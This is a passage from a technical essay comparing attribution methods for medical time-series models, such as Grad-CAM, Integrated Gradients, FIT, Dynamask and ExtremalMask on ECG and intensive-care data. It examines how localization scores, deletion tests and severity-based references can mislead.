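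where xᵢ is the reading and bᵢ is the baseline value. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the strip and for the baseline, which is a useful property. But a reading that sits on the baseline always gets zero, however much the model depends on it. Suppose the average gradient is 0.5 everywhere. A reading 2 units above the baseline gets 1.0, and one 0.02 units above it gets 0.01.

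*Grad-CAM* uses a late layer of the network, where each learned pattern detector has an activation for every coarse stretch of the strip. It weights each detector by how strongly the model's score responds to it, adds up the weighted activations, and stretches the result back to the length of the strip. A standard 18-layer network of this type shortens its input 32-fold by the last layer. If Suh and colleagues' modified version does the same, Grad-CAM has only about 64 values for eight seconds of ECG, one per eighth of a second.

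### Equal degradation, unequal localization

The two scores can diverge even when both attributions correctly identify the windows the model relies on. For example, one abnormal beat might fill 12 windows of a 128-window strip, and the model might rely entirely on the 3 windows that contain the beat's QRS complex. Two attributions could both rank those 3 windows highest, but one might rank the abnormal beat's other 9 windows next, while the other ranks 9 windows from the spikes of normal beats next.

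Their localization scores are 12/12 = 1 and 3/21 = 0.14. Their degradation scores are identical, at about 0.98, because the probability drops sharply once the 3 decisive windows are masked, and masking the rest makes no difference. An attribution gets a higher localization score for marking the whole beat, including stretches the model doesn't use.

Grad-CAM's broad, smooth peaks are well suited to covering a whole beat, while Integrated Gradients is badly suited to it because much of a heartbeat lies close to the baseline. Results from the pointing game, which counts only the reading with the highest attribution, support this explanation. Integrated Gradients scores 0.684 there and Grad-CAM 0.705, so Integrated Gradients finds an abnormal beat nearly as often.

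Integrated Gradients may mostly be finding tall spikes. In Gumpfer and colleagues' comparison, its attributions followed the height of the signal more closely than any other method's, with an average rank correlation of 0.69. It scored 94.4 for right bundle branch block but did worse than random for ischaemia (−14.6) and atrioventricular block (−9.0), two conditions in which the diagnostic part of the trace is low. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar problem with gradient-based attributions. They matched experts' time annotations fairly well overall, but weakened where the trace crossed the zero line in the middle of an important stretch and over the long, low T wave at the end of the beat.

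Premature ventricular beats often have unusually large spikes, so a method that simply highlighted the tallest spikes would do well in the pointing game. It might also do well on degradation, since replacing a window with its average changes a spike far more than a flat stretch. The two measures therefore can't rule out that Integrated Gradients partly reflects the shape of the ECG instead of how the model uses it.

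Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) did not replicate Grad-CAM's high degradation score in *Signal or noise?*, which compared 12 methods using 873,710 ECGs and nine diagnoses. They gradually disturbed the 30 per cent of readings that each method ranked highest and measured how well the models still performed. All the models started with an average AUROC above 0.95. Disturbing the readings chosen by SmoothGrad, which averages saliency over noisy copies of the input, lowered it to about 0.50, no better than guessing. For most other methods it ended near 0.75. For Grad-CAM it was still 0.92, so the models had barely needed the readings that Grad-CAM ranked highest.

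The difference is probably due largely to the task. Suh and colleagues' network had to find one odd beat among eight or ten, and a map with a value every eighth of a second is precise enough for that. Arends and colleagues gave their networks a single averaged heartbeat, so the question was which part of the beat mattered. The two studies also used different replacement values, which can change the result of any deletion test. On this evidence, I would trust Grad-CAM to pick out a beat but not a wave within it.

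### What the confidence filter misses

A low localization score could also result from a poor model. To rule this out, Suh and colleagues scored only strips that the model had correctly classified as containing a premature beat, with a probability above 90 per cent. On average, about 3,272 of the 4,000 test strips with premature beats qualified. They reasoned that any remaining failure would come from the attribution method.

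The filter removes strips that the network classified wrongly or with low confidence, but a confident, correct classification can still be based on the wrong evidence. If patients with frequent premature beats also tended to have noisier recordings, a network could learn to respond to the noise and still classify most strips correctly and with high confidence. An attribution that highlighted the noise would be faithful to the network but would get a poor localization score.

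Timing is a subtler difficulty, which can arise even when the model has no flaw. A premature ventricular beat usually has a wide, misshapen spike, but a premature atrial beat usually has a normal one because the impulse takes its ordinary route through the lower chambers. The main clue to an atrial beat is therefore often that it came early. Half of the premature-beat strips in the test set are atrial.

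Suppose a patient's heart beats every 0.8 seconds, then produces an atrial beat after only 0.5 seconds, and the next beat follows 0.9 seconds later. If labels are cut halfway between spikes, the early beat's label starts 0.25 seconds before its spike and ends 0.45 seconds after it. The label excludes the preceding spike and the earlier beats that show what spacing is normal for this patient. A cardiologist needs these to recognize the beat as early, and a model that works by timing must use them too. An attribution that correctly treated them as important would lose marks in both the localization score and the pointing game.

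*DeepArrhythmia* (2026), which uses the interval between beats as one of three cues for classifying them, gives some evidence that this context matters. Its system classified abnormal beats less accurately when they were first or last in a ten-second window, where they have neighbours on only one side. Centring the window on such a beat removed the difference. Normal beats were almost unaffected.

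Grad-CAM may even benefit from the problem. Each position in a late layer draws on a wide stretch of the original trace, so a network could compare the spacing of several beats and record the result at the early beat's position. Grad-CAM would then highlight the early beat, as the label requires, although much of the evidence came from its neighbours. Suh and colleagues pool the two types of premature beat, and separate scores would help show whether this happens. A more direct test would be to move the early beat to its expected time without changing its shape. A collapse in the model's probability would show that the model was using timing.

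The filter also excludes the cases that matter most for alarms, normal strips that the network wrongly classifies as abnormal. These are equivalent to false alarms, but they contain no abnormal beat to serve as a reference, so Suh and colleagues' method can't test whether an attribution explains the mistake correctly.

### Checking attributions across a whole data set

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, addressed the uncertainty about the model by choosing a task where the relevant part of the signal is obvious. They trained networks to predict the height of one wave in each of the 12 leads, either the P wave before the spike, the R-peak itself or the T wave after it. A network that predicts the height of the T wave should depend mainly on the T wave, so a good attribution should peak there.

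Wagner and colleagues tested each of four methods in six experiments, covering two networks and three waves. Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation put most weight on the R-peak even when the network was predicting the height of another wave, and Grad-CAM had a similar bias. Wagner and colleagues concede that a network might use the R-peak as a reference point within the beat. They report that only saliency gave the correct region the most weight in all six experiments, although they write in a caption that all four methods favoured the QRS complex.

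This ranking is almost the reverse of Suh and colleagues', in which saliency was among the weaker methods. Saliency has also done poorly in other tests. It scored −8.6 for ischaemia in Gumpfer and colleagues' comparison, and when Arends and colleagues randomised the network's weights, its maps kept some of their pattern. The best method seems to depend heavily on the task, so a method's success at finding premature beats is a weak reason to use it to explain anything else.

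After choosing saliency, Wagner and colleagues used it to compare networks with cardiologists' rules. They took the 100 strongest predictions for each diagnosis from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs. A separate network divided every heartbeat into 24 segments, so they could average the attributions by segment and by lead. The averages show what a network does consistently, whereas a single heat map might be a fluke or a hand-picked example.

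The results mostly agreed with the rules. For an old heart attack at the front of the heart, cardiologists look for abnormal waves at the start of the QRS complex in leads V1 to V3, and both networks concentrated on that part of the beat in V1 and V2. For a thickened left ventricle, a common rule adds the height of the R-peak in V5 to the depth of the S wave (the dip after the R-peak) in V1. Both networks gave the R-peak in V5 the most weight but showed little sign of using the S wave.

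*Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports that, for correctly classified samples, the average attribution was 61.4 per cent on the QRS complex and 19.7 per cent on the P wave, and describes this as matching clinical expectations. As with the bundle branch maps, however, a method that only followed the height of the signal would give much the same result. Agreement is more convincing when the expected region changes with the diagnosis and the attributions move with it, as they did between leads in Wagner and colleagues' results.

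An attribution map also can't show which property of the signal the model used. In left bundle branch block, for example, the QRS complex is wider than 120 milliseconds, but no single reading contains that width. Wagner and colleagues therefore added a test of *concepts*. They collected ECGs with a wide QRS complex and others chosen at random, and found the direction in each network's internal activations that best separated the two groups. They then checked whether a small move in that direction raised the network's score for the diagnosis, and it consistently did in both networks. The same technique could be applied to early beats. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that averaging heartbeats doesn't work for these, because it removes any variation in the time between beats.

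One of their findings shows that a label can be wrong. They grouped the attributions for ECGs labelled as a particular type of old heart attack. For the smaller of their two networks, 69 per cent of the ECGs in one distinctive group came from women, compared with 53 per cent of all the ECGs with that label. The network gave the ECGs in this group an average probability of 0.27 for a heart attack at the front of the heart and 0.41 for being normal. The researchers examined ten of the women's ECGs in detail and concluded that modern standards would class them as normal variants. The network's uncertainty was therefore better justified than the labels. A confidence filter would have removed most of these cases.

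### When colouring the ECG changes the explanation

*Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* reports an experiment that makes it even harder to assign blame. The experiment concerns the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. An interval that is too long for the patient's heart rate can lead to a dangerous rhythm. Doctors can judge the risk with a chart called the QT nomogram.

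The researchers trained two identical networks on pictures of single heartbeats from 22 healthy volunteers in a drug trial. One was trained on ordinary black traces, and the other on the same traces with the area under the QT interval coloured according to the nomogram. The researchers tested both networks on people with epilepsy from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and used eight attribution methods to explain the at-risk beats. The first visit had 125 such beats, from 17 people.

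*Localisation* here measures how much an attribution concentrates on an approximate outline of the QT region. *Stability* measures how similar the attribution stays after small changes to the input, and *faithfulness* is the result of a deletion test. The table gives the medians for four of the methods at the first visit, with the plain trace before the coloured one.

| Method | Localisation | Stability | Faithfulness |
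|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.695 → 0.809 | 0.525 → 0.704 | 0.023 → 0.626 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.692 → 0.801 | 0.601 → 0.739 | 0.014 → 0.628 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.673 → 0.693 | 0.996 → 0.999 | 0.000 → 0.003 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.825 → 0.736 | 0.008 → 0.006 | −0.190 → 0.517 |

Grad-CAM's maps were almost perfectly stable and had practically no connection with the predicted risk, so stability alone is no recommendation.

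The large gains in faithfulness came mostly from differences in how well the networks detected at-risk beats. The colour network detected 85 of the 125 at-risk beats and the plain one only 23, and disturbing an image can't lower a risk score much if the score is already low. On the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, the advantage in faithfulness disappeared, and for saliency and Integrated Gradients it reversed. The advantages in localisation and stability persisted for six of the seven methods compared.

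This is a problem for the reasoning behind Suh and colleagues' filter. Both networks were right about those 20 beats and the attribution methods were the same, yet the maps for the plain traces matched the QT region less well. The score was higher for coloured traces, so the attribution method can't be the only cause of the lower score. The lower score also doesn't prove that the plain-trace network was using bad evidence, since its maps were about as faithful as the other network's. Twenty beats are very few, but they are enough to show that a localisation score depends on the combination of method, model and input format.

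The cause of the improvement is still uncertain. Colour may have taught the network to rely more on the QT region, in which case the attributions correctly reflected a change in the model. Or it may simply have filled a mostly blank region, giving the attribution methods more to highlight there. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with an arbitrary colour scheme. If meaningless colours improved localisation just as much, little of the gain would be due to clinical knowledge. The existing comparison can't settle this, because the colours and the risk labels come from the same nomogram, so the colours nearly give the network the correct label.

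Telling whether the method or the model is at fault requires changing one of them while keeping everything else the same. Gumpfer and colleagues changed only the method. In one experiment, Arends and colleagues instead trained each network ten times from different random starting points and explained every version with the same method. The average correlation between the resulting maps ranged from 0.29 for guided Grad-CAM, a hybrid of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. Some of the differences between maps may reflect real differences between the networks, since two networks can reach the same answer from different cues.

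Retraining also gives a sense of how large a difference must be to need explaining. Suh and colleagues averaged their scores over five runs, with new data splits and starting points each time, but they don't report the spread of the attribution methods' scores. Grad-CAM's lead of 0.003 over Integrated Gradients on degradation could easily be chance. Its lead of 0.26 on localization is much less likely to be chance, but may be due more to the shape of its maps than to their reflecting the model more accurately.

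## Learned masks on intensive-care records

Intensive-care records have no equivalent of the beat labels in ECG collections. One record can hold hundreds of signals over a week, and clinicians have rarely marked which readings should have set off an alarm. Developers of attribution methods for these records have therefore relied on deletion tests and simulated data in which they know what the model should use.

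Three of their methods, FIT, Dynamask and ExtremalMask, suit models that update their risk score whenever new readings arrive. FIT fills gaps in the record with generated readings. Dynamask and ExtremalMask are *learned masks*, which use optimisation to search for a small set of readings that is enough to reproduce the model's output.

### FIT

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed FIT (short for "feature importance in time") to explain changes in a prediction. Every hour, a mortality model receives a new reading of each signal and revises its estimate of the patient's chance of dying. FIT scores a new reading by how much of that revision it can account for alone:

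I(S, t) = KL(Pₜ ‖ Pₜ₋₁) − KL(Pₜ ‖ P_S)

Here S is the reading, or group of readings, at time t that FIT is scoring. Pₜ is the model's prediction from everything up to time t, and Pₜ₋₁ is its prediction one step earlier. P_S is its prediction from everything up to time t − 1 plus only S from time t. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

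KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum covers every outcome y, in this case death and survival. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical.

P_S is the hard part, because the model can't run with most of an hour's readings missing. FIT gets round this in three steps:

1. It trains a second network, the *generator*, to predict each hour's readings from the earlier ones, including how the signals vary together.
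2. It keeps the real reading S and draws the hour's other readings from the generator, given S.
3. It runs the model on the result, repeats the draw several times and averages the predictions.

Suppose the estimated risk of death rises from 0.10 to 0.40 in an hour, which makes the first term 0.311. With only the new blood pressure reading, the model estimates the risk at 0.35. The second term is then 0.005, so blood pressure scores 0.306. With only the new heart rate, the model estimates the risk at 0.12, and heart rate scores 0.059. With only the new temperature, the estimate falls to 0.08. Temperature scores −0.076 because 0.08 is further from the final estimate of 0.40 than the original 0.10 was.

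FIT keeps one reading and replaces the others from that hour, the reverse of single-cell occlusion. This helps with redundant signals, which occlusion underrates, as it did the low pressures in the toy alarm. If systolic and mean pressure fall together, keeping either one reproduces most of the rise in risk, so FIT would give both a high score.

But FIT explains only changes in the predicted risk. If the risk stays at 0.90 for six hours, the first term is 0 and no reading can score above 0, although a nurse would still want to know why the alarm is sounding. FIT also credits a reading only for its effect on the prediction at the same time step. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, using simulated data in which a spike in one signal switches the label from 0 to 1. They measured how well each method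 singled out the spike, on a scale where 1 is perfect. FIT scored 0.803 when the label switched immediately and 0.002 when it switched two steps later. Their own method, WinIT, averages a reading's effect on the predictions over a window of later steps, and scored 0.996 on the delayed version.

FIT also depends on a good generator. When Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced the generator with the last reading carried forward on one simulated data set, the AUROC for finding the important readings fell from 0.72 to 0.53, little better than guessing.

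### FIT's deletion tests on MIMIC-III

Tonekaboni and colleagues had no importance labels for real patients, so they used deletion tests. They took 22,988 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. One network used 48 hours of hourly values for eight vital signs and 20 laboratory tests to predict whether the patient would die in the next 48 hours, with an AUROC of 0.79. Another predicted whether the patient would receive interventions such as ventilation or drugs to raise blood pressure. For each patient, the test removed the 50 readings that a method ranked highest, out of about 1,340, and carried forward the last reading before each. Leung and colleagues later repeated the mortality test with their own network. The table shows how much the AUROC fell when each method's chosen readings were removed.

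| Method | Mortality, 2020 | Intervention, 2020 | Mortality, 2021 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.133 ± 0.025 | 0.050 ± 0.012 | 0.073 ± 0.007 |
| Simple occlusion | 0.095 ± 0.042 | 0.058 ± 0.009 | 0.067 ± 0.008 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.056 ± 0.014 | 0.068 ± 0.015 | 0.020 ± 0.004 |
| Dynamask | – | – | 0.082 ± 0.007 |
| WinIT | – | – | 0.099 ± 0.008 |

In 2020, FIT performed best on mortality but did worse on interventions than both simple occlusion and Integrated Gradients. Neither result is secure, because FIT's margin of error overlaps with occlusion's on mortality and with Integrated Gradients' on interventions.

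The choice of patients probably helped FIT too. For the 50-reading mortality test, Tonekaboni and colleagues picked patients whose estimated risk had changed by more than 0.85. They did this to make sure that the removed readings mattered, but it favours a method that explains changes in risk, as FIT does. When they instead removed every reading in the top 5 per cent of a method's scores, the AUROC fell by 0.046 with FIT and by 0.045 with DeepLIFT, a gradient-style method. In the 2021 rerun, FIT beat simple occlusion by only 0.006.

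The ranking also depends on how the test removes a reading. Blood pressure at 10:00 resembles blood pressure at 11:00, so masking one hour removes little information. As Leung and colleagues explain, the 2020 test therefore also replaced every later reading of the same signal. Flagging heart rate at hour 5 removes 44 readings, while flagging it at hour 47 removes two. With its 50 choices, a method that favours early readings can remove far more of the record than Integrated Gradients, which tends to favour late ones. Leung and colleagues tried two fairer rules. One stopped replacing a signal once it had moved by a standard deviation, and the other also fixed the total number of replaced readings. Both changed how the gradient methods compared with occlusion and FIT, although WinIT still ranked first.

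Despite these flaws, a deletion test can give good reason to reject a ranking without any clinician's label. If masking one method's top 50 readings barely changes the model's output, and masking another method's top 50 under the same rule changes it a lot, the first ranking has missed something the model depends on.

The deletion test can't show that the model relies on the right things. In these data, the researchers filled in missing vital signs with averages, so a reading that exactly equals the average may mean that nobody took a measurement. A model could learn that unmeasured patients tend to be healthier. A faithful attribution would then rank the filled-in cells highly and do well on the test, but a clinician who objected to the map would be right that the model relies on the wrong things.

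A fall in AUROC also depends on whether a reading helped the model, not just on whether the model used it. If a faulty sensor raised the estimated risk of a patient who survived, masking its reading would improve the AUROC, even though the model had used it. Leung and colleagues therefore also report the average change in prediction, which counts both increases and decreases.

### Dynamask

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, take a different approach. Their method, Dynamask, gives every cell in the record a mask coefficient between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the coefficients together. In one version, the masked value of signal i at time t is

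x′ₜ,ᵢ = mₜ,ᵢ · xₜ,ᵢ + (1 − mₜ,ᵢ) · μₜ,ᵢ

where xₜ,ᵢ is the real reading, mₜ,ᵢ is its coefficient, and μₜ,ᵢ is the signal's average over a few time steps on either side. A coefficient of 1 keeps the reading, 0 replaces it with the local average, and values in between blend the two. The optimiser looks for the mask M (the full set of coefficients) that minimises

L_error + λₐ · L_size + λ_c · L_smooth

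where λₐ and λ_c are weights that set how much the second and third terms count. For a model that predicts classes, the terms are:

- L_error = −Σ f(X)ₜ,ₖ ln f(X′)ₜ,ₖ, summed over times t and outcomes k. X is the real record, X′ is the masked one, and f(X)ₜ,ₖ is the probability the model gives to outcome k at time t. This term is smallest when masking leaves the predictions unchanged.
- L_size = ‖sort(M) − rₐ‖². The user chooses a fraction a of cells to keep. Sort(M) lists the coefficients from smallest to largest, rₐ is a list of the same length with zeros followed by a fraction a of ones, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared differences.
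- L_smooth = Σ |mₜ₊₁,ᵢ − mₜ,ᵢ|, summed over times and signals. It adds up the jumps in each signal's coefficients from one time step to the next.

The size term pushes coefficients towards 0 or 1. With ten cells and a set to 0.2, a mask of eight zeros and two ones has a size penalty of 0, while a mask with every coefficient at 0.2 has a penalty of 1.6. The user can repeat the search with different values of a to find the smallest mask that keeps the error below a chosen limit.

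The smoothness term favours unbroken runs. Over six time steps, the masks 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 both keep three readings, but the first has a penalty of 5 and the second 2. The mask 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, whose run reaches the end of the record, has a penalty of only 1.

When Dynamask replaces masked readings with a local average, it may overlook values that are abnormal but steady. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose local replacements to capture rapid changes, such as a sudden rise in blood pressure. But if a patient's pressure has been 55 mmHg for five hours, the neighbouring readings also average 55. Masking a reading in the middle of that stretch changes nothing, so Dynamask may treat it as unimportant even if the low pressure is the only reason for the alarm.

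On simulated data where a third of the readings mattered, Dynamask marked 32 per cent of them as important and Integrated Gradients marked 87 per cent. Crabbé and van der Schaar's own test on MIMIC-III replaced each method's top-ranked readings with the signal's average over the stay, and predictions shifted most when Dynamask had chosen the readings. However, Dynamask's coefficients are nearly binary, so many cells tie, which makes some scores unreliable. On a similar simulated task, Leung and colleagues found that Dynamask's precision–recall score fell from 0.278 to 0.038 when they calculated the area under the curve without interpolation, while the other methods' scores barely changed.

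### ExtremalMask

Enguehard (2023) objected that fixed replacements come from work on static data and have little justification for time series. His method, ExtremalMask, trains a network to produce the replacements while it learns the mask. It minimises

λ₁‖M‖₁ + λ₂‖g(X)‖₁ + L(f(X), f(M·X + (1 − M)·g(X)))

Here g is the new network and g(X) is the set of replacement values it produces for record X. ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of absolute values, λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, and L measures how far masking moves the model's prediction. The first term keeps the mask small. The second pulls the replacement values towards 0, which is each signal's average if the data have been standardised. Without the second term, g could copy the record and every mask coefficient could be 0, which would leave the prediction unchanged but explain nothing.

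Enguehard's method has no smoothness term and doesn't guarantee that the learned replacements are realistic. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) argues that methods of this kind can produce unrealistic inputs. Fan, Cadigan and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions"*, looked for this problem on one synthetic data set and didn't find it. They also found that Enguehard's main results generally held up, despite some discrepancies. One of those results was that the method works better when it keeps as few readings as possible without changing the prediction than when it masks as few as possible to change it.

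In Enguehard's tests on MIMIC-III, Dynamask did no better than Integrated Gradients, but in the 2021 rerun its effect on AUROC was about four times that of Integrated Gradients. The rerun replaced all later readings of a flagged signal, which disadvantages methods that favour late readings. Enguehard also reports problems in Dynamask's original code, which may explain some of the difference.

### Predicting circulatory failure every five minutes

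Shashank Yadav and Vignesh Subbian argue for learned masks in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*. They trained a model on HiRID, a public collection of Swiss intensive-care records, to predict every five minutes whether a patient would have circulatory failure in the next 12 hours. Circulatory failure here means lactate above 2 mmol/L plus either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with a drug that acts on the blood vessels. The model was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.97.

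Yadav and Subbian then applied 14 attribution methods to two patients, each with a complete seven-day record and more than one episode of failure. They judged the resulting maps by eye, without a deletion test or ratings from clinicians.

A model that predicts at every time step needs a separate explanation for each prediction. A stay with 231 signals and 2,016 time steps has 465,696 cells, so explaining every prediction produces about 939 million attributions. Yadav and Subbian point out that there is no clear way to merge them. They compared gradient and occlusion maps for predictions five minutes apart and found large differences, although they expected the patient's condition to have changed little. Methods that altered one cell at a time were impractically slow, and their maps looked like random noise.

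The differences between neighbouring maps may not come from flaws in the attribution methods. A new lactate result could arrive within those five minutes, and a faithful map should then change. The choice of time steps is also awkward, because both patients were already in circulatory failure and the task is to predict failure before it begins. The model may never have been trained to give sensible outputs at such steps.

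The occlusion, ablation and permutation maps had a more serious fault that is easier to diagnose, because they assigned importance to readings taken after the prediction. Yadav and Subbian had designed their model so that each prediction could use only current and earlier readings. If the design worked, masking a later reading would change the score by exactly 0, and any nonzero attribution to it would be an error in the method or the software. For example, the software might have added up the changes across all 2,016 predictions instead of measuring the change in one.

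The error could also be in the model, a version of the CrossFormer network, which processes neighbouring time steps together in segments. Blocking later segments would not stop the model from using later readings in the segment that contains the prediction. A developer could check for this without a clinician by masking every reading after the prediction and seeing whether the score changes. If it does, the model is using later readings, and if not, the attribution is wrong.

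Dynamask and ExtremalMask did much better by Yadav and Subbian's standards. Their maps varied less from one time step to the next, and importance rose as the onset of failure approached. FIT's maps changed abruptly. RETAIN, which uses its own attention weights as attributions, gave nearly all signals high importance once failure had begun. Yadav and Subbian conclude that learned masks are more reliable for this kind of task. They have in mind developers checking a model, and leave evaluation with clinicians to future research.

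Learned masks produce one map for the whole stay, so there are no separate maps to merge. However, Dynamask learns that map from the total error across all predictions (the sum over t in its error term). A high coefficient at 10:00 could reflect the prediction at 10:05 or one made six hours later, so the map doesn't explain any particular alarm. To explain a single alarm, a developer would have to end the record at that alarm and count only the error in that prediction.

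### Smoothness as a built-in assumption

Dynamask's objective penalises maps that aren't smooth, so its maps would tend to be smooth even if the model used the record erratically. A smooth map that rises before onset would still look right, because doctors expect most patients to deteriorate gradually. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe smoothness as a prior belief or a preference of the user, and the penalty is optional.

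The penalty on jumps can hide evidence that the model relies on. Suppose a single reading is important and its neighbours are not. Including only that reading adds two jumps, which raises the penalty by 2λ_c. Because the size of the mask is fixed, the optimiser could instead drop the reading and extend an existing run by one cell, which adds no jumps. If dropping the reading raises the error by less than 2λ_c, the map will leave it out.

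Smoothness also affects agreement with clinicians. If a clinician marks an unbroken stretch of falling blood pressure, a smooth mask will usually overlap with it better than a scattered one, regardless of which inputs the model used. *GARLIC* proposes penalising high importance on normal values, which could also raise agreement regardless of the inputs used.

Yadav and Subbian attribute the smoothness of mask-based methods to constraints on continuity over time, but ExtremalMask's objective has no such constraint. Its smooth maps are therefore better evidence that the model itself uses the record smoothly, though they could have other causes. Intensive-care data sets often repeat a laboratory value until the next result arrives, so the inputs are already smooth. Also, if the search starts with every mask coefficient at the same value, coefficients that hardly affect the prediction will keep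 similar values.

The rise before onset could also come from the data. The definition of circulatory failure includes lactate and blood pressure, and both are likely to move towards the limits it sets before onset. A map that only followed those signals would therefore rise too.

Three fairly easy experiments would help to separate these explanations. A developer could set λ_c to 0, refit Dynamask, and see whether the rise persists. They could also fit the masks to a copy of the model with randomised weights. If a mask still rose smoothly before onset, the rise would have to come from the records or the mask's objective. Tonekaboni and colleagues ran this test on FIT, and its scores lost their resemblance to the originals as more of the network was randomised, which is the desired result. Finally, the developer could fit masks to false alarms, where there is no onset for importance to build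 towards.

### Variation between runs

One map per patient can't show whether the method would give the same map again. *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) addresses this with *Monte Carlo dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network each time it runs. Repeated runs give a range of values for each cell. If two cells both average 0.8, but one ranges from 0.75 to 0.85 and the other from 0.4 to 1, a developer should trust the first more.

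They report that the masks were inconsistent between runs. To make them converge, they added a term that favours clear-cut coefficients and another that penalises variance across signals and time. They intend this to preserve the information about uncertainty, but, as with Dynamask's smoothness term, an objective that discourages variation makes low variation weaker evidence that the model depends on those readings.

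Consistent maps can still be uninformative, as Grad-CAM's were in the QT experiment. Dropout also does not capture the differences that come from retraining the alarm model from scratch, which were large for some methods in Arends and colleagues' ECG study.

### A wider comparison of clinical attributions

Two patients are too few to show which methods are reliable. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, March 2026) is a much larger reproducibility study that uses records from MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III. The researchers trained three kinds of network on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). They then explained the networks' predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

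They scored each method with two deletion tests. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the model's probability after removing the features a method ranks as important, and *sufficiency* is the fall after removing those it ranks as unimportant. The overall score is comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), so a method with a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.05 scores 0.285. The table shows how often each method beat random highlighting and how often it beat Integrated Gradients.

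| Method | Beat random highlighting | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The Chefer method weights a network's attention maps by their gradients, so it applies only to the six combinations with attention. GIM is a gradient method designed for large language models. A method with no information about the model would beat random highlighting about half the time. If the nine comparisons were independent, such a method would win at least six about one time in four, so the results for DeepLIFT and LIME are unimpressive. It would win all nine about one time in 500.

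The Chefer method did poorly on only one network, which predicted length of stay with 24 per cent accuracy, compared with about 58 per cent for the other two. Fan and colleagues suspect that the network's poor training caused this. A bad model can make an attribution method look bad, even on a test that doesn't use clinicians' labels.

Speed also matters if a hospital wants to check every patient. Explaining all 137,778 mortality samples would take an estimated 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36 per cent faster than LIME, and the Chefer method was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients.

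Fan and colleagues didn't test FIT, Dynamask or ExtremalMask, so their results don't show whether learned masks are better. The results do make it harder to dismiss Integrated Gradients, one of the methods whose maps Yadav and Subbian judged poor on HiRID. Both studies may be right, since Yadav and Subbian judged how the maps looked over time, while Fan and colleagues measured how much the highlighted inputs affected the output. If a model's reliance on its inputs really does change abruptly, the more faithful map will look less smooth. Running learned masks and Integrated Gradients on the same HiRID alarms, and measuring how far each method's top readings move the score, would show whether the smoother maps are less faithful.

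## Severity scores and clinician ratings in place of importance labels

Muhan Yeo and colleagues come close to such a comparison in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, a recent study of MIMIC records. They ran Dynamask, FIT, WinIT and Integrated Gradients on the same networks and scored each method for faithfulness and agreement. They had no importance labels, so they used a severity score calculated automatically from the record and four clinicians' ratings of a new method's output.

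The networks take as input 48 hours of a patient's record, with up to 135 signals. The records come from 28,626 stays in MIMIC-III and 46,140 in MIMIC-IV. Networks of five designs predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, or a stay of more than seven days. Each network makes one prediction per record, so none is an alarm model, but an alarm model would use many of the same signals.

### Turning SOFA into a reference

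The *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment*, or SOFA, grades six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure). Yeo and colleagues used these limits for the mildest and most severe grades of failure:

| Organ system | Grade 1 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Ratio of blood oxygen pressure to inhaled oxygen fraction below 400 | Below 100 |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale of 14 or less | 5 or less |
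| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg | High doses of drugs that raise blood pressure |
| Clotting | Platelets below 150,000 per microlitre | Below 20,000 |
| Liver | Bilirubin above 1.2 mg/dL | Above 12 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine above 1.2 mg/dL | Above 5.0, or urine below 200 mL a day |

Each reading gets its organ's SOFA grade at that time, and any reading with a grade above 0 counts as severe. A creatinine of 1.3 therefore counts the same as one of 6. SOFA does not include lactate, heart rate or temperature, so even very abnormal values of these apparently count as not severe.

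In the toy alarm, SOFA marks two of the six cells as severe, the pressures of 64 and 60. The Shapley values were 0.24 for the 60, 0.20 for the heart rate of 100, 0.16 for the 64, and 0 for the rest. Pairing each severe cell with each of the other four gives eight pairs, and the severe cell ranks higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 0.875.

The *AUPRC*, the area under the precision–recall curve, gives more weight to the top of the ranking. It is calculated by going down the ranking, noting at each severe cell what share of the cells so far are severe, and averaging those shares. Here the shares are 1/1 at first place and 2/3 at third, so the AUPRC is 0.83. For a random ranking, the AUPRC is roughly the share of all cells that are severe, which was 0.19 in the study.

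The Shapley values explain the toy alarm correctly. They still miss a perfect score, because the alarm uses heart rate and SOFA does not.

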